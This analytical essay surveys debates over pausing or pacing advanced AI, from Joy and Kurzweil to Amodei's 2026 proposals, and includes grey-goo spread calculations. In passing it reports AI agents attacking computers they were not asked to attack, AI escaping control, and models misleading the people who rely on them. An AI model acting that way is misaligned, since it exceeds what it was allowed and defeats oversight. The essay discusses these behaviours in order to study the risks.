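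These calculations all leave out people not yet born. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who would have lived later, a tiny reduction in risk can justify a long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. He now deliberately sets future people aside and promises to return to them. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this omission infuriating because policymakers may read Bostrom's paper as advice. He adds in *Full speed ahead!* that most people don't want the trade-off in Bostrom's model, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of humanity before they risk everyone's life.

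Barnett has two replies about future people. The first is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. That is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future, but extinction is an exception, because we can be sure that an extinct species will have no descendants. The second is that machines that killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the future would not be empty. This will persuade only people who think the machines' lives would be a fair substitute for human ones.

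The calculation counts only deaths from disease and extinction, so it also omits other harms. A delay might prolong poverty, or leave people exposed to a pandemic that better AI could have helped to stop. But it might also give societies time to prepare for mass unemployment, or prevent a small group from using AI to seize power.

The sum also doesn't establish that delay lowers the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, if chips and training methods kept improving while nobody trained larger models, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people no time to adjust. A brief pause might also become permanent if people postponed the launch each time its date arrived, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer balking at cold water.

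### Enforcement

More found the idea of a worldwide agreement laughable. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, and he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that promised wealth and health. Kurzweil argued more specifically that nanotechnology was where the long trend towards smaller components led, and that countless separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes, which would have left an inspector with no obvious place to start.

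Advanced AI has turned out to be easier to police than this, because it still depends on large datacentres and scarce chips. Even Bostrom, who is wary of long pauses, can imagine the United States and China suspending their largest training runs while inspectors check that the biggest centres are idle. More's nuclear example is also less discouraging than he thought. Eight decades after Hiroshima, nine states have nuclear weapons. That is a failure if the aim was abolition, but the world would be more dangerous if forty states had them.

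Copying makes enforcement harder. Once a developer or a thief has put a finished model on the internet, nobody can recall it, so inspectors have a much better chance of stopping a new model than of withdrawing one that is already online.

Rivalry between states is the greater obstacle to a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Statement from Ray Kurzweil, Inventor, Best-Selling Author and Futurist* (Kurzweil, 2023) explains that he refused to sign because the criterion was too vague and because those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. Better drafting can fix the vagueness, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use, but it can't make the American and Chinese governments prefer mutual restraint to the chance of winning, or convince either that it knows about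 all of the other's datacentres.

Some advocates of speed go further and treat the outcome as fixed. Mechanize titled a post "The future of AI is already written". Drago disagrees in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. If the post's title were literally true, it would also weaken the argument about lost benefits, because caution could only delay a technology that was certain to arrive.

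### Advantage to the least scrupulous

Ray Kurzweil feared that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Max More called a ban that only some people observed "unilateral disarmament". He hoped that Bill Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of the new technologies, a reference to the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler.

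Freitas and Merkle support the same point with an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 because it was worried about high explosives. As a result, according to Reynolds, German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way round. The example is weaker than it sounds, because nearly seventy years separate the act from the missiles of 1944, and the act restrained private experimenters, whereas the German army paid for the missiles. The British state was free to build long-range rockets but spent its money on other things.

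Terrorists lack the chips and electricity to build a leading AI model today, so a partial ban would mostly benefit governments and companies that ignored it. Bostrom adds that a government might exempt its own security services, which would move the work from companies to the military and make it more secret. This is a serious objection to the bans that are politically easiest, such as one that a single country adopts with an exemption for defence. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement that both leading powers join and can verify.

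The comparison with disarmament also assumes that whoever builds the technology can control it. Bombs give a country an advantage over countries without them because they go where it sends them. If the makers of a superintelligence could control it, More's comparison would be good, and a ruthless state that built one first might dominate the rest. If they could not, that state would suffer along with everyone else. People who cite the danger of falling behind are therefore assuming that developers can control such a system, which is the main point in dispute.

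### Blocked defences

Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to ban research on self-copying machines would fail, and would slow the responsible groups that would have built defences more than they slowed others. Freitas had earlier concluded that defences against such machines were feasible but would take a great deal of work, so stopping that work would leave no defence against attackers. Joy had distrusted such defences, but by late 2003 he had moved some way towards his critics, saying that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

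Kurzweil cited the computer virus as a precedent for successful defence. It was a wholly artificial replicator that had not existed a few decades before, and people had feared that more sophisticated viruses would destroy computer networks. Instead, programmers developed what Kurzweil called an immune system. He estimated the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people write them and society responds in a fairly relaxed way. He argued that the response to a lethal replicator would be "vastly more intense".

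Kurzweil gave no source for his estimate, but computer networks have survived another quarter of a century of viruses. This is strong evidence that a dangerous replicator does not always win. It is less reassuring because the defenders had advantages that may be missing elsewhere. They could examine each new virus, write a repair and send it to millions of machines within days. They could also respond late, because an infected computer can be wiped and started again. Intense effort does not make up for the lack of these advantages. Millions of people died of Covid-19 even though scientists produced vaccines against it in 2020 faster than anyone had produced a vaccine before.

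The same source also supports the opposite conclusion. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which warned that the number of computer viruses proves how many people enjoy releasing replicators. They also describe a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer whose free software let anyone create a destructive virus by answering a few questions. If self-copying nanomachines ever became as easy to make, defenders would have to deal with bored teenagers as well as hostile states.

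The analogy with computer viruses works best for present AI systems. Programmers can study a harmful AI agent, block it and correct the fault, much as they do with a virus. But a superintelligence, unlike a virus, might understand its guards better than they understood it. Attack and defence are also harder to separate in AI. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, acknowledges that an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used to carry one out. If so, developing defensive AI faster would also speed up the danger.

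Current advocates of faster AI development make a related claim, that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Barnett lists aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer as people used them widely, found the faults and corrected them. He thinks AI models have improved in the same way, and sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence. This is a good argument against trying to perfect AI in theory before anyone uses it, but it doesn't apply to an error that nobody survives to correct. One reader also pointed out to Barnett that people learn from experience more easily when change is gradual, which weakens his argument as a case for speeding up AI.

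Bostrom expects safety researchers to make their quickest progress once they have a nearly finished superintelligence to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before its full release. His model assumes this burst of progress, which is plausible because engineers learn more from a real engine than from a drawing. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, objects that a late pause would be harder to achieve than an early one. Bostrom's plan would indeed require companies and governments to stop when they are closest to gaining the benefits of superintelligence.

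### Surveillance

Enforcing a worldwide ban would require worldwide surveillance. In More's view, such coercion would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". *AI pause will likely backfire* raises a similar objection, arguing that a worldwide pause is unlikely to succeed and that the institutions needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an irreversible disaster like the one the pause was meant to prevent.

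The objection that a ban on AI would need intrusive surveillance grows stronger as the ban becomes broader or lasts longer. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use at the largest datacentres do not have to read private messages, and they would intrude on a few companies about as much as nuclear inspectors intrude on power stations. A ban on research would need more surveillance, because it reaches into universities and private conversations. So would any ban that has to last until a dangerous model can be trained on a home computer.

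Critics of bans also face a surveillance problem. Kurzweil expected the police to need computer-assisted monitoring to stop people from misusing the new technologies, and he thought balancing this with privacy would be one of the century's hard problems. Freitas and Merkle recommend more monitoring so that defenders can detect an attack early. If anyone may own a tool that can kill millions, somebody has to watch the owners, and there are many more owners than large datacentres. A limited ban might therefore require less surveillance than a free market in dangerous systems.

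### Narrow relinquishment

None of these early critics wanted to allow everything. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how finely to separate what to give up from what to keep. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines must receive their copying instructions from a secure central computer, so the copying stops if the computer stops sending them.

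Where safer methods existed, More was willing to consider voluntarily giving up inherently dangerous ones. Freitas had gone further in 2000, proposing an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for raw materials and copy themselves, but he would have let computer simulations of them continue. In their book, Freitas and Merkle defend this approach by pointing out that societies already sort most technologies by risk. Anyone may buy a road flare, only licensed professionals may handle larger fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a few states.

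This works well for nanotechnology because the dangerous feature can be separated from the useful one. A factory can make things molecule by molecule without containing any machine that could survive outdoors, so industry would lose almost nothing from a ban on free-living replicators. With AI, the useful and dangerous features may be the same. Barnett argues in a reply to readers that people both want and fear general-purpose AI agents because such agents could speed up all kinds of technical work. He doubts that specialised medical AI could replace them. He notes that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because scanners also depend on other industries, such as helium liquefaction.

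Barnett is probably right about the most capable systems, but narrow rules are still possible. Developers could agree, for example, never to release an agent that can copy itself to other people's computers without permission. Hospitals don't need that ability. A ban on everything beyond today's models would sacrifice far more, and its advocates can't defend it by pointing out how little was lost by giving up free-living nanomachines.

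### The Luddites and the label

People who propose even narrow restraint are often called Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They took their name from Ned Ludd, who had supposedly smashed two knitting frames in 1779 and may never have existed. According to The New Republic's *The New Luddites*, they opposed "machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machines that harmed the common good. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, over the protests of the poet Lord Byron, and soldiers suppressed the movement.

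The Luddites' present-day defenders say that using the name as an insult misrepresents them. *Specters of Ludd*, Loeb's review of Gavin Mueller's 2021 book *Breaking Things at Work*, describes skilled craftsmen who began breaking machines only after Parliament had ignored their appeals. They targeted workshops whose owners had used the new machines as an excuse to cut wages. They objected to what the owners were doing, and the machines were the owners' most vulnerable property. This does not prove that breaking the machines was wise. Industrialisation eventually made most people much richer, but the Luddites were right that it would make them poorer, and nobody had offered them a share of the gains.

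The label "Luddite" discourages even mild criticism of technology. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) observed that people had begun to introduce minor complaints with "I'm no Luddite, but". Its example was a White House advisory council that assembled a panel on computers in schools, invited almost nobody who doubted the idea, and then stressed how unanimous the panel was. Three years later, Joy felt obliged to assure his readers that he was not a Luddite, after a long account of the software he had written. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "luddite" among the many insults that sceptics have used against people who worry about AI.

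Joy's essay illustrates why calling an argument Luddite doesn't settle whether it is right. It quotes a passage by Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, about a future in which machines do everything better than people. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens without anyone handing over power or the machines seizing it. If people do keep control, the passage continues, a small elite will hold it and will no longer need anyone else's labour. The passage had alarmed Joy when he read it in Kurzweil's book, which names the author only on the next page. He began showing it to friends and watching their faces when they discovered who wrote it.

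Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and added, "He is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument." Joy is right, though one can agree with him and still reject the argument. A proper rebuttal would explain how the drift into dependence could stop. People might insist on keeping staff who can run a power grid by hand, for example, or rival systems might give voters a real choice. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether such measures would work.

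Kurzweil used the same device in his reply to Joy, quoting an unnamed "observer" who was again Kaczynski. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can keep modern medicine while discarding the chemistry, physics and computing behind it. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but he rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that people should give up all modern technology. He thought the whole was worth having, and concluded that people should not give up any broad part of it.

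Someone who opposes technology as such would have reasons that apply to vaccines and bicycles as well as to AI. Most advocates of restraint have narrower reasons, concerning systems that could escape human control. How people describe themselves is a poor guide to which view they hold. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning wrote in her 1990 manifesto that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology", yet she proposed dismantling both computer technologies and genetic engineering. It is more useful to ask what a person would forbid, and whether their reasons would also justify forbidding much else.

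*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* challenges the idea that people can support technology in general and make a single exception for AI. If AI comes to do most of the world's research and work, stopping it would be like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later progress depended on it. Advocates of a pause need not be against technology, but their exception could hold back a lot of progress, depending on where they draw the line. One reader replied that economic growth would still speed up to more than 5 per cent a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would keep finding new uses for it, including in robots. The author answered that many proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict those robot makers.

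## Positions between a ban and full speed

Many people want neither a ban on advanced AI nor the fastest possible progress. Some rely on the ordinary ways societies control technology, such as laws, markets and protests. Others want to deliberately slow the most dangerous work and speed up work on defences.

### Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy

Joy saw humanity entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argues that Joy had studied the technologies in isolation and left out the governments, courts, markets and social movements that shape them and can act as brakes. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had made the same mistake when they expected a nuclear power plant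 in every home, and so had the companies that expected no trouble selling genetically modified food.

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid applied this criticism to organisms that multiply out of control. Their example was an Australasian seaweed spreading over the sea floor off France and California, where it had no predators. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can organise against a threat, as they do with epidemics and computer viruses. Someone who compares a dangerous machine with an invasive weed may therefore describe the threat well but leave out how people would respond to it.

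They also thought that futurists skip steps. Once someone has taken the first step, it is easy to treat the rest as trivial and count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". In 1974 nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Joy went from computer simulations of nanomachines to nanomachines out of control, and from small molecules that copy themselves to a species of robots. If a disaster needs five more steps, and each independently has an even chance of happening, the chance of all five is 1 in 32. Once people have taken the first two, it rises to 1 in 8.

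Brown and Duguid did not think Joy should have kept quiet. A warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts, which makes it a "self-unfulfilling" prophecy. One of their examples, a poor one, was Thomas Malthus, who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. By their own later account, he was wrong because farm output rose and families in industrial cities became smaller, and neither change was a response to his warning. They added that his reasoning had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor, so an exaggerated warning can itself do damage.

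The idea still complicates any appeal to past false alarms. A danger that people averted can look much the same afterwards as one that never existed, so the absence of a predicted disaster is weak evidence that the warning was foolish. Brown and Duguid concluded that society had to act to prove Joy wrong. They wanted new institutions for the new technologies, comparable to the nuclear regulators that followed the atomic bomb.

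### Whether social controls need weak machines

Brown and Duguid had another reason to be calm about robots. They thought computer science was hardly any closer than it had ever been to a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. That is no longer true. Current AI models converse fluently, write software and solve problems that defeat most adults.

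Most of the argument about social controls does not depend on this premise. Nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops worked, and people restrained them anyway. AI companies need land and electricity for their datacentres, and they must answer to courts and customers. Johnson (2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI and datacentres in the American elections of November 2026 in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Brown and Duguid accused Joy of ignoring this kind of pressure.

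But the controls were easier to rely on when the machines were weak. Voters and regulators seemed to have decades to respond, and they may not have that long if AI improves from month to month. Weak machines also had no part in the institutions that controlled them. Brown and Duguid wrote that artificial life would remain a metaphor rather than a threat at least until it could, for example, enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. AI models can already debate, and officials can use them to draft laws. Unlike a modified soybean, an AI might also mislead the people who rely on its advice. Society may still be able to control AI in time, but Brown and Duguid's examples give much less reason to expect it.

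### AI as a normal technology

A newer version of the argument allows for far more capable machines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so through people and organisations. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

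Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on separating several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and businesses then decide whether to use the products, and use gradually spreads through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change in society. A hospital, for example, has to test a diagnostic program, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, during which more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

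By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had moved some way towards people who expect faster change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. But they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics are wrong to expect superintelligence to remove every social obstacle.

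Other people see the obstacles but want to keep them. They answer the promise that AI will soon cure most diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but would also ask how to make the trials faster.

To reduce the risks of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) prioritise resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making the leading models safe will not protect anyone from a person who uses a different one. Resilience helps regardless of who or what causes the harm. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack by a criminal, a hostile state or an AI agent that has escaped control. The backups are also worth having if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, whereas drastic measures against superintelligence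 would, they argue, have made matters much worse.

A critic suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A better objection is that the obstacles do not slow everyone equally. A criminal does not need a committee's approval to use AI, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

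Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and in their tests expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments long before it can do a whole project well.

Resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals, power companies and governments would have to change how they work, and Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change slowly. If dangerous abilities arrive faster than the defences, their reasoning supports slowing AI somewhat, and they accept that this can gain valuable time. Resilience also doesn't help after a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. It is a much better response to cyberattacks, economic upheaval and most pandemics than to the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

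### Speeding up defences

People who think that every useful technology will arrive eventually can still try to influence the order. In 2002 Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speeding up those that lower it. A vaccine that is ready before a virus escapes can save many more people than the same vaccine two years later. Because the strategy only has to change the timing, it can succeed where a permanent ban would fail. But it requires people to know in advance which technologies will protect them.

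Eric Drexler's "active shield" shows how difficult that can be. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed nanomachines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys bacteria. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere. That claim is too strong, because engineers could design defenders that cannot copy themselves or that stop without a regular signal. But the shield would have to work everywhere and act before anyone could check its decisions, so a mistake could do enormous harm.

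Joy's objection does not apply to every defence. A vaccine, an air filter or a repaired software flaw cannot spread across the world and destroy things, which is a good reason to speed up such defences first. With AI, a program that blocks dangerous requests resembles an air filter, because when it makes a mistake, it usually just blocks a harmless request. A powerful AI with authority to hunt down other AI systems would be much closer to Drexler's shield, and Joy's objection would apply to it.

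### Amodei's proposal to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, though not to stop training them, so that safety research would have time to catch up with AI's capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

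Amodei also thinks the extra time would be useful now, though people could have done little with it in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way or to act coherently in the world. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show some of the faults that worry researchers, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

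This is a plausible reason to expect that a delay would lower the danger, but the same reasoning could always support waiting for a slightly better model to study. Next year's models will presumably be both more instructive and more dangerous than this year's.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block it if the danger was unacceptable. Amodei still called stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", because people would lose its benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

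Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the quality of its alignment. No safety or security incident prompted the decision.

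Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. Johnson reports that it also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. According to Constantin, more than 100 additional staff were moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards.

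Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei called this an experiment and suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

### How much time the delays would gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress and assumes that research and development continue during the delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The expected postponement is short because pretraining is only one part of progress. While they wait, researchers can improve existing models, try new methods on a small scale and prepare a better training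 run for January.

Waiting periods do more because they apply again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. Auditors would check the companies' figures.

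| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
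| Capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Even the 60-day wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, because researchers could keep working with an earlier model that was only slightly worse. If the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, the wait would have to last nearly six months to gain one year. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and nobody can check them against an earlier case of AI automating its own research. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

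The estimate of two to three days also leaves out what Anthropic meant to do with the six weeks. If the company prevents the theft of its next model, or corrects a fault in how it trains the model, it may reduce the danger without postponing any capability. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a three-day delay would mean at most about 510,000 deaths. It would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 16,000.

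Several critics think such measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but now thinks 85 would be nearer, and wants the driver to stop. The comparison fits if nobody can see the danger coming and one error is fatal, but a driver who stops is safe, whereas Anthropic would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

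One reader of StanislavKrym's post made the same point with invented numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic lowers that chance by stopping alone. But every company can believe that its rivals would do worse.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risk "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The criticism is fair and matters for policy. Pacing is sensible if a year or two of careful work is enough, but if the problem needs decades, pacing helps mainly by giving governments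 time to agree on something stricter.

They also disagree about method. According to Johnson, Amodei would rather block models that lack adequate safeguards than limit computing power, because blocking them gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. Lifland prefers a limit on computing power. Experts will dispute judgements about whether a model is safe enough, while an auditor can more easily measure how a company uses its chips.

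Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei's first essay appeared. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A rule that slows everyone may suit the company in front. Delaying its own model is harder to explain as self-interest, although another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between training runs. Independent evaluators could check this if every frontier company gave them roughly the same access as employees, as Amodei wants.

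### Where people disagree

People on all sides of the argument disagree about four questions:

1. How far could a dangerous AI grow before something stopped it? Joy feared copies that multiply without end, and Amodei fears AI that improves faster than people can understand it. Brown and Duguid expected a replicator's surroundings to limit it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the effects of AI.
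2. Could people contain it? Yudkowsky and Soares think that inspectors could find the large datacentres, at least for now. Amodei wants to guard the weights of the best models against theft. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available and want societies to prepare for that.
3. What goals would it have? Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI built with today's methods would pursue something its makers did not intend. Barnett sees no evidence that the good behaviour of current models is a pretence, and Amodei believes that careful training can keep an AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool and worry more about the people who use it.
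4. Does restraint work? More and Kurzweil expected broad bans to fail and to help the least scrupulous. Brown and Duguid thought that protesters, customers and regulators could slow a technology without a ban. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, but he also wants Congress to make such precautions compulsory.

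## Grey goo: does AI copy itself and grow without a natural limit?

Joy took his idea of endlessly multiplying machines from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that outgrow real ones and crowd the world with inedible leaves, and artificial "bacteria" that digest almost anything, drift on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Such machines are called grey goo because they could beat all other life at reproducing and still be less interesting than crabgrass, though they need not be grey or gooey.

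Drexler had described grey goo without calculating its speed. In the spring of 2000, soon after Joy's essay appeared, Freitas made the first systematic attempt to work out how quickly it could spread and what would slow it down, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*.

### From one replicator to the whole biosphere

Freitas began with the smallest machine he thought could digest living matter of every kind. It had about 70 million atoms, weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms (roughly as much as the smallest living cells) and took about 100 seconds to build another. The carbon in the world's living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. If each new part goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total mass M grows exponentially from its starting value M₀:

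M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here t is the time elapsed and τ is the time constant, 100 seconds. Solving for t gives

t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or just over two hours. Almost everything happens at the end. Ten minutes before the finish, the replicators have converted only about a quarter of one per cent of the carbon.

Sums like this are easy to do, but on their own they are of little use for prediction. If a bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms doubled every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh all life on Earth in about 34 hours. Some bacteria do double that fast in good conditions, yet they haven't taken over in billions of years, because each kind can digest only certain foods, within a certain range of temperature and acidity, and soon runs short. To predict what a replicator will do, we need to know which limit it will meet first.

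At about 10 metres a second, the average wind speed, goo released in one place would take about a month to reach everywhere, though an attacker who released it at 10,000 sites could cut that to six hours. Crowding also slows its growth. Lorrey (2000) pointed out on the Extropians' mailing list that only the replicators at the edge of a mass can feed, because those in the middle are surrounded by other replicators. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the area covered grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Scarce elements could cause further delay. The nanomachine designs of 2000 contained so much sulphur that collecting it might make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

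Freitas found that waste heat sets a tighter limit. He estimated that turning living matter into diamond-like machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is hotter:

P(goo) + P(sun) = 4πR²εσT⁴

The left side is the heat from the replicators and from sunlight. R is the Earth's radius, T is its average surface temperature in kelvins, ε measures how readily the surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. Faster conversion therefore makes the planet hotter. Freitas estimated the heat from the final doubling at about 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth four degrees warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, so it would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or close to 20 months, to shed the heat from the final doubling. He chose four degrees because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming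 immediately.

Goo that let the planet reach an average of 27°C could work faster. It would grow freely for less than two hours, until it weighed 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. Heat would then slow its growth, so that the last 17 doublings took about seven months. The same doublings would take about three years in the cooler case, where the 20 months cover only the final one. Very slow goo might never consume all living matter, because plants would grow back faster than it could eat them if it removed less than a threshold that Freitas put between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year.

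He concluded that in every scenario he examined, people who kept watch would have time to respond. He recommended using satellites to look for hot spots on the Earth's surface and setting up a long research programme on defences, as well as the moratorium on foraging replicators.

### How much warning there would be

The 20-month case assumes that the goo produces too little heat to be noticed. The cryptographer Hal Finney thought this absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York without measuring the global temperature. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules was possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, the seven-month estimate falls to about three weeks.

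Finney found the proposed defences just as lopsided. The most thorough one would have 10²¹ microscopic robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. This would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while Freitas assumed that the attackers' machines were less efficient than green plants. Yudkowsky (2000), who now campaigns to stop superintelligence, wrote that Finney was "right about everything" apart from a complaint about the paper's title.

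The next day, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney imagined an attacker who scatters billions of seeds around the world before any of them starts to copy itself. He calculated that goo causing four degrees of warming would have to grow about 70-fold to produce enough heat to boil water everywhere. That would take six or seven doublings, "a matter of minutes". More exact arithmetic gives about five doublings, which would leave even less time. Judging by Freitas's figure for its heat capacity, living matter would take an hour or so to heat up, but this lag would also delay the four-degree rise that serves as a warning.

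Bradbury (2000) replied that he had mainly meant the satellites to catch accidents. An accidental release starts at one point, so a satellite that passed over every few hours or days would detect the growing hot spot. This is a good answer for accidents, and the limits from wind and crowding support it. It doesn't address Finney's attacker, who avoids those limits by spreading the seeds first.

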